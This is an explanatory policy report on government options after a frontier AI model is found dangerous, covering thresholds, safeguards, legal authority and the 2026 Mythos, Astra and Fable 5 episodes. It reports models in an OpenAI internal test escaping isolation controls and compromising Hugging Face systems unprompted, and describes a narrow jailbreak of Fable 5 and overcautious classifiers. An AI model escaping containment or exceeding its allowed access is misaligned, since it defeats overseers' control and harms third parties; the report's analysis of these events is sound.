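# What a government can do after learning that a frontier AI model is dangerous

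## What does a government learn, and what could it do about it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and test new ones for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, mainly helping with biological or chemical weapons and breaking into computer systems. A danger threshold is a level of such an ability, set by a developer or a law, above which a model could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards. A safeguard is anything that lowers the risk, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, a check on who the users are, or stronger protection for the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it.

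Developers and outside evaluators sometimes notify a government when they find that a model has crossed a threshold, or may have. OpenAI gave this kind of notice publicly on 7 August 2026, about a model named Astra, and released the model 27 days later. What officials can do in such an interval depends partly on the law, but also on how much they know and whether the model is still inside the company.

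### Thresholds and safeguards

When a government learns that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has usually set that threshold itself. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies and found capability thresholds in nine of the policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Both let developers choose the levels.

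OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches the company's line for cyberattacks, called Critical, if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. The line may move, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the document that sets it, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

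Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people, to design and deploy a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Both thresholds depend on what people can do with the model's help, whereas OpenAI's cyber threshold depends mostly on what the model can do alone. The effect of a model's help is probably harder to measure, because a direct test needs human participants.

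Developers do not normally halt a model because it crosses a danger threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical, the next level up, needs them during development too. Astra reached Critical, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, though it would still strongly consider pausing in some cases. It argues that if one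 careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. If that reasoning is right, it is also a reason to give somebody other than the developer the power to stop a model. Anthropic largely accepts this, writing that having third parties govern all the relevant developers would likely be the best way to carry out its recommendations.

### What a notice contains

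OpenAI's post of 7 August is a useful example. OpenAI gave the threshold in full and said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It listed safeguards, including isolated test environments, tighter network access, stronger protection of the weights, and monitors that read the model's written-out reasoning and can interrupt risky activity. It had paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard, and it promised to test the model with government agencies. The post contains no scores, no measure of how well the safeguards hold, and no release date beyond calling Astra "upcoming".

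A finding like this can understate or overstate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, treats a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools and prompting may draw out more later. But it also states that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were, because it could not rule this out. In early August, then, Astra might have been well past the threshold or somewhat short of it. The difference matters to an official deciding how hard to press hospitals and power companies to patch their systems. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, and the release followed on 3 September.

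Anthropic's main public account of danger, its Risk Report, is fuller and slower. It comes out every three to six months and covers test results, safeguards, the remaining risk and the company's reasons for going ahead, apart from anything it redacts. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but only for the risks of sabotage by the model itself and the automation of AI research. A finding about biological weapons risk from an unreleased model triggers neither rule. This is partly reasonable, since few people can misuse a model that only staff can reach, but a health agency hoping for months of warning depends on Anthropic volunteering it. For the higher biological threshold, Anthropic plans to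 identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers, along with advice on early detection and response. This would probably help a health agency more than a test score would.

An agency that tests a model directly does not have to rely on any of these documents. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing under voluntary agreements with developers.

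### Six responses, in order of force

1. Prepare defences. Officials can warn the operators of vulnerable systems, help them fix flaws, and watch for attacks, and they need nobody's permission. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the case for hurrying: AI now gives defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage", which they should use before attackers have the same tools. This is also the response that costs a developer least, though OpenAI calls in the same paper for binding security requirements on developers.

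2. Ask questions. The government can ask for test results, for the release date, or for access to the model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement of this sort. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

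3. Request a delay. The developer can say no. It may also say yes fairly readily if the delay is short: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November that his company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks of its own accord, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

4. Demand safeguards. Here the government tells the developer to meet certain conditions before it releases the model or goes on offering it. The American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026, would work this way. The National Security Agency would review a model for 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations.

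5. Restrict who has access. Developers already do this by staged release, which means opening a model to a few vetted users before the public. OpenAI first offered Astra to businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and kept the strongest cyber features for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A government can also impose a restriction: in June 2026 the United States cut off access to two Anthropic models.

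6. Order withdrawal or, if the model is not yet out, forbid its release. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The order is rough, because a demand for a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build could hold a model back longer than any request for a delay.

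### When the notice arrives

A government may learn that a model is dangerous while the developer is still training it or using it only internally, or when the model is finished but not released. It may also learn after the developer has released a hosted model, which users reach over the internet while the developer keeps the weights, or after the developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

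A model can do harm even at the internal stage, as events in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation, with safeguards turned down so that the test would show the models' full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI afterwards wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) of strengthening its safeguards "across all stages of the training process". By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was describing separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

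The table shows what remains physically possible at each moment. Whether any law permits it is a separate matter.

| Response | In training or internal use | Finished, not released | Released as a hosted model | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare defences | Yes, with the most time | Yes, perhaps with weeks | Yes, but attackers may already be users | Yes, and it matters most here |
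| Ask questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only of known holders |
| Request a delay | Yes, of training or internal use | Yes, of release | Only of wider access or new features | No |
| Demand safeguards | Yes: isolation, monitoring, security | Yes: filters, vetting of users | Yes, the developer can add them | Barely, since holders can remove them |
| Restrict access | Yes, to named staff | Yes, to vetted testers | Yes, by cutting off users | Only at services that host the model |
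| Order withdrawal | Yes, as an order to shut down | Yes, as an order not to release | Yes | No, copies are beyond recall |

A government keeps most of its options after a company releases a hosted model, though using them then disrupts customers who have built things on it. It loses many of those options once the weights are published. A rule can also fail to cover a stage of a model's development. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that a company offers to third parties, and to incidents outside structured testing. But the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast points out.

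### Information, influence and authority

A government has information when it knows what a model can do. It has influence when a developer has its own reasons to do as officials wish, such as a contract it wants to keep or a law it hopes to avoid. It has legal authority when it can give the developer an order that a court will enforce. A government can have one of these without the others, though people often conflate them.

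A government may have the power to compel information about a model without having the power to hold it back. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Biden administration used it in an executive order to make developers report on their training runs, security and safety test results. The order, which President Trump has since revoked, gave the Commerce Department no power to hold back a model whose results looked bad. A bill that House members introduced in June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026), but a reporting duty by itself would not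 provide that power either.

Influence is harder to measure, because a company seldom says why it gave in. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators and gave them deep access to its internal models and systems. It said the work would "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the administration and several AI companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* goes further and treats the agreements as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. But California had also sued OpenAI that week, and the company's own models had embarrassed it all summer. The accord probably had some influence, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

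A US agency can give a private company a binding order only if a statute or the Constitution authorises it. An executive order can tell agencies how to use the powers they have, but it cannot create a new power over private parties. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order. According to MeriTalk, Executive Order 14409 states that its framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

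In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues reviewed existing US statutes to see whether the government could track and license advanced chips and frontier models without new legislation. Their short answer was "no". They found partial powers that might help, the most promising being the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic sanctions, conditions on federal money and consumer protection law. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 goes further, authorising the government to seize or shut down electronic devices in a national emergency, possibly including computers and servers, but they thought its use unlikely. Their estimates of what the government is likely to do predate the events of 2026 and so deserve somewhat less weight, but tracking and licensing would still require a new statute.

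Some developers now want Congress to legislate on frontier AI safety. Amodei's proposal of 30 November includes independent safety testing and would let the government block models that the tests show to be unsafe. Republicans and Democrats have both backed bills on frontier safety. However, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain while one party controls Congress and the other controls the White House.

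## Does notice achieve anything without the power to act?

Until Congress passes such a law, an American official who hears that a model is dangerous has to rely mostly on the developer's goodwill. The law professor Perez found in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that state laws make companies report, assess or disclose risks, but give nobody the power to stop a system.

A sceptic would say that notice on these terms is close to worthless. Officials would read the test results, and the developer would still release the model on the day it had planned. If hackers then used the model to shut down a hospital network, reporters would ask the officials why they did nothing, and the developer could say that it had told them. Notice might then protect the developer more than the public. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab complained in April of relying on "a handful of private actors who aren't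 accountable to the public" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*).

The case for notice is that a government has power over many people besides the developer. It can order its own agencies to fix their systems, put pressure on banks, and remind power companies of their existing duties. Legislators learn what they need to legislate about. And a developer that has just told officials its model is dangerous will find it awkward to refuse their requests. "The government has to know about this stuff," Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April, according to Reuters.

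Two notices from 2026 give some evidence on who is right.

### Claude Mythos Preview: who knew, and when

Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By 29 March, Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic also briefed staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend infrastructure such as banks and power plants, according to an unnamed company official cited in the Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*.

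Officials therefore had at least nine days before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Their best-documented action in that time was a phone call about a week before the launch, in which Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent discussed AI safety with the heads of large technology companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*.

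The response sped up once the news was public. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that on launch day Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest banks to make sure they were defending their systems. A week later the White House budget office told Cabinet departments that it was preparing safeguards so they could use Mythos themselves. Anthropic briefed the technology chiefs of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

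New powers over Anthropic would not have fixed the problems federal agencies had in getting and using Mythos. Two weeks after launch, the National Security Agency was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA, the agency with the most obvious use for it, had only had a briefing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA had by then lost more than a third of its staff. In June, when CISA's access was arriving, federal technology leaders were complaining that the national cyber director's office had not properly told them how to use the model, according to Defense One (2026).

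Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, implied that notice gave officials influence over the release. He said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back from the public "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives a different reason for not releasing models of this class, which is that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It says Anthropic would release them once it had such safeguards, and mentions no promise to wait for officials. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class behind new filters, and three days later the government cut off foreigners' access to it. This is hard to reconcile with an agreement to wait until officials were satisfied, though they may have changed their minds after the release. Hassett's account is also risky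 for the administration, because officials who claim credit for a delay will probably share the blame for what follows it.

### What defenders found and what they fixed

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or run important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first, according to Anthropic (2026). After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic gave no total for how many flaws the partners had fixed.

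Better figures exist for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects and reported what it found to their maintainers. In May, Coopersmith (2026) copied the company's running count to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) last updated the count on 2 November.

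| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled. In May, Anthropic partly blamed the low number of patches on timing, because finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. By November, those 90 days had passed for all 1,596 flaws it had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, they would cover only 39% of them.

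Anthropic's counts miss some patches that maintainers release without an advisory, and they include flaws found by other Claude models. No outside firm checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before they went out, so some are false alarms. A patch also protects only the users who install it. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, was suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it, and that Mythos was no better at finding flaws than other models. The security firm AISLE found some support for that last claim when freely downloadable models detected several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. However, its researchers first gave the models the faulty sections of code, which removed much of the difficulty. Anthropic now publishes a cryptographic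 fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm it did not alter the details.

The main limit on patching seems to be maintainers' time. A serious bug that Mythos finds takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies fixing their own code did much better, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a Claude model already on sale. So a government that receives a notice like this could do a lot of good by paying for maintainers' time, which requires no authority over the model's developer.

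Most of these repairs happened because Anthropic gave the model to people who could use it, not because it notified the government. It could have given them access without telling officials anything. Officials did help expand access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of work with the US government, among others, before the company added about 150 organisations on 2 June.

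### The policy that followed

The clearest official response in the US was a directive that binds only the federal government. In June, CISA gave federal agencies new deadlines for fixing flaws, as short as three days for the most dangerous, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). CISA was responding partly to how quickly AI can turn a newly found flaw into an attack, and it also cited the priorities of Executive Order 14409, as CyberScoop reported. R&D World (2026) traces that executive order to alarm in Washington over the new models.

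Britain had no more power over Anthropic than the US did, and probably less influence. Its AI Security Institute still tested Mythos, according to a speech by the security minister (UK government, 2026). Anthropic says the institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. On 15 April, two ministers wrote to business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that once took rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, in *AI cyber threats*). A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier AI and act on them, in line with their existing security duties.

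Ofcom's letter suggests that a government without power over the developer can still act, by making demands of the companies that attackers would use the model against. Those demands also remain useful when the next models arrive, which an order stopping Mythos would not have prevented. Clark expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese developers to publish open-weight equivalents a year to eighteen months after that, according to Fortune (2026).

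### Astra: a shorter warning

OpenAI's notice about Astra was public from the start, and the company told a reporter first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had reached its finding only the night before, so any agency that heard privately could have known only a few hours before the press.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and described the evidence. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them so that it could run commands on a user's computer when the user opened a web page. It also found a way to gain full control of a machine with a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account. In a separate test on recent browser flaws, it discovered two more that were previously unknown, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's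 maintainers.

OpenAI then did roughly what a cautious regulator might have asked for. It limited the strongest cyber features to a few testers, delayed parts of Astra's development and its release, and trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also added further filters as a backup.

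Apart from OpenAI's promise to test Astra with government agencies, its two posts don't mention any action by American or British authorities, such as a request for delay, a condition on the release or an order. OpenAI presents every delay and limit as its own decision. This is weak evidence that the governments did nothing, because officials may have tested the model or pressed the company in private. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that either government changed when or how Astra came out.

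This notice also helped defenders less than the one about Mythos. Selected companies could use Mythos Preview to search their own code throughout the nine weeks between its announcement and the public release of a model in its class. Astra's 27 days were less than a third of the usual 90-day disclosure period, and neither of OpenAI's posts describes a programme that gave outside defenders access to the model before launch. A hospital could learn from the August post that it should hurry, but not which of its systems to fix. Short warnings may become normal as releases become more frequent. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

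Neither case tests the sceptic's main worry, that a developer will give notice and then refuse to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access on their own initiative, and Anthropic kept briefing the administration while it was fighting the Pentagon in court. Companies that volunteer a warning are probably the ones most willing to act on it. OpenAI also decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough. An official who disagreed could have argued with the company but could not have overruled it without some other legal power. Even a legal power might not be enough for systems that act on their own. Perez had two language models sort about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element for systems that act on their own was mostly technical.

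### When there is nothing to patch

Both cases concern hacking, where notice probably does the most good. A system's owner can use the same model to find the flaws an attacker would find, and once somebody has written a patch, copying it takes almost no effort.

Biological misuse lacks both advantages. A model that helps somebody design a pathogen does not also produce a vaccine, and a vaccine takes time to develop, test, manufacture and distribute. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines arrived about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. In an interval as short as Astra's, officials could, for example, alert laboratories and hospitals or ask DNA synthesis companies to watch for certain sequences. Those steps would make an attack harder to carry out or easier to spot, but they would not make people immune.

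More therefore depends on the developer's safeguards. In April OpenAI limited access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, because of biosecurity concerns, according to R&D World. Governments can help to check such measures without any power to impose them. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025 to look for weaknesses, according to OpenAI. But if the institute found a serious weakness the week before a launch, it could not fix the public's vulnerability to biological threats as Mozilla patched Firefox, so it would need the developer to delay the launch.

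## What happened when the United States cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, US officials told Anthropic to take its newest public model offline. Anthropic did not do so until the Commerce Department forced it to that evening. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

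### The release and Amazon's report

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The same day, it gave a second version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Both versions run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block whatever looks dangerous. According to Perez, the classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that they were so cautious that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after launch.

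Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once, but Anthropic expected somebody to find one eventually.

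Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Bessent.

It is unclear whether Jassy volunteered this. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon who say that he raised it on a call about something else, and that White House officials sent him to Bessent. Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*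 (2026).

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story, cites two White House officials who say they had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 others already had it and, the officials say, took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic revoked the company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denies that it withheld the name. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency wanted export controls then, but others in the administration urged caution. So the jailbreak probably triggered the order but was not the only reason for it.

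### The letter of 12 June

One person on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Other outlets have also reported the 90-minute deadline, but their sources know or share Anthropic's position and may include the same person. The deadline would have passed at 2.30 p.m., but the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

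A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Bloomberg later saw a copy. It was an is-informed letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's report as carried by News Times (2026). The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees because it covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States.

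Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in all regions, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. A developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship could perhaps have kept serving Americans. But officials had spent the day trying to get Fable 5 withdrawn altogether, so they were presumably content with the wider effect.

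### Two accounts of the same Friday

Most of the officials' account is anonymous. Cai and Haslett rely on two administration officials and a senior White House official, and Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* summarises what they said. Anthropic has published its view of the jailbreak, but its side of the phone calls also comes mainly from unnamed people. Demir's (2026) *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* quotes one of them from Axios.

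| Disputed point | Officials | Anthropic's side | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government clear Fable 5 before launch? | Anthropic had not complied with a voluntary testing scheme | Anthropic tested the model with the government and received approval | One unnamed official in The Spokesman-Review; one unnamed source in Demir |
| Did officials try persuasion first? | Yes, "begging them for hours" | No, they set a deadline and gave no details of the threat | Unnamed people on both sides, in Hindustan Times |
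| Could officials reach Dario Amodei? | At first they heard that he was at a wellness retreat | "Absolutely false"; he joined within about 75 minutes | Unnamed officials; an Anthropic spokesperson and a person close to the company, in Hindustan Times |
| How bad was the jailbreak? | The National Security Agency saw enough evidence of a serious vulnerability | It exposed minor, known flaws that other models also find | One unnamed official in Hindustan Times; a published statement by Anthropic |

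The officials' complaint about testing is weak because the testing scheme came from Executive Order 14409, which was only ten days old. Agencies still had most of their 60 days to work out which models it would cover.

Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One spoke of its "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access instead of dismissing the fault as isolated. Nolan reports that the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the fault or pause access. Anthropic probably could not have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, so if that deadline was real, the only way to meet it was to withdraw the model.

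Anthropic's technical case is stronger, though the company has a stake in the outcome. Anthropic repeated Amazon's work on other models and reports that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer.

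Anthropic's account is slightly inconsistent and incomplete. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but also said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the model had found small, known flaws, but did not mention the exploit code that it acknowledged on 30 June.

The disagreement is partly about what a narrow jailbreak implies. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so a user who gets past them usually gets something harmless. It says Amazon's technique is an example of this. An official could accept this and still worry, because Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to release without the classifiers, and someone who gets past them once may do so again with worse results. Tests of other models cannot rule that out. But the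 same worry existed on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 after telling the government its plans several times and hearing no objection, according to a source close to the company. Anthropic argues that if a narrow jailbreak were generally grounds for recalling a model, almost every new release would halt, since all the safeguards in use have this weakness. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

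### How the models came back

According to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By then an official had set out two conditions for lifting the order: Anthropic had to account for everyone who had received Mythos, a condition unrelated to what Amazon found, and make Fable 5 harder to jailbreak.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "certain trusted partners" could use it without a licence. The exemption covered organisations named in an annex to the letter and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. More than 100 US institutions got access, according to Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Model to 100+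 U.S. Institutions* (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government cared most about who had the model, because it could check a list of 100 institutions, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to DW, which cites a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic committed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

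Anthropic promises to give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, so that the partners can test both before a broad release. It does not promise to wait for their approval before releasing a model. It also promises to assign staff to work with the partners, provide computing power for their tests, and tell them about significant jailbreaks.

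Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 the day before, but only to the approved US organisations, and was still coordinating with the government about access for other partners in the US and abroad. The government therefore kept a say in who could use Mythos 5 even after the licence requirement ended.

### Testing the fix

The main technical change was a new classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it stops that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure is the company's own, and it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block new techniques. The classifier also makes Fable 5 block harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

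CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic is the only source for their opinion. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His post confirms that a review took place but doesn't give its results. If CAISI did think the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, its findings weaken the case for the order that its own department had issued.

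### What the suspension cost

Fable 5 had been public for three days when it became unavailable, and it stayed unavailable for nearly 19 days. Michael Semick, who was using it to build software for a marketing start-up in Seattle, told the Washington Post that losing it would slow him down but not stop his business. The National Law Review article warned companies that had built the model into their products that their internal tools might be sending requests to a controlled model automatically, or letting foreign contractors use it indirectly.

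Nolan called the controls an "existential threat" to Anthropic, which had filed to list its shares. That looks overstated now, though nobody knew in mid-June how long the controls would last.

The order also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 for defence. The approved US organisations waited two weeks to get it back, and foreign partners waited longer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported uncertainty among allies "whose cyber capabilities were stunted by the loss". Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, complained on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that Canadians could not use American models while loopholes let the chips used to build them reach China. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it was unlawful, according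 to the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief and the first to sign their letter, compared the order to giving Fable "the death penalty" for a traffic offence. The signatories argued that security research should improve products, not get them banned. Their concern is serious because a developer that could lose its main product over a bug report has less reason to invite outsiders to look for bugs.

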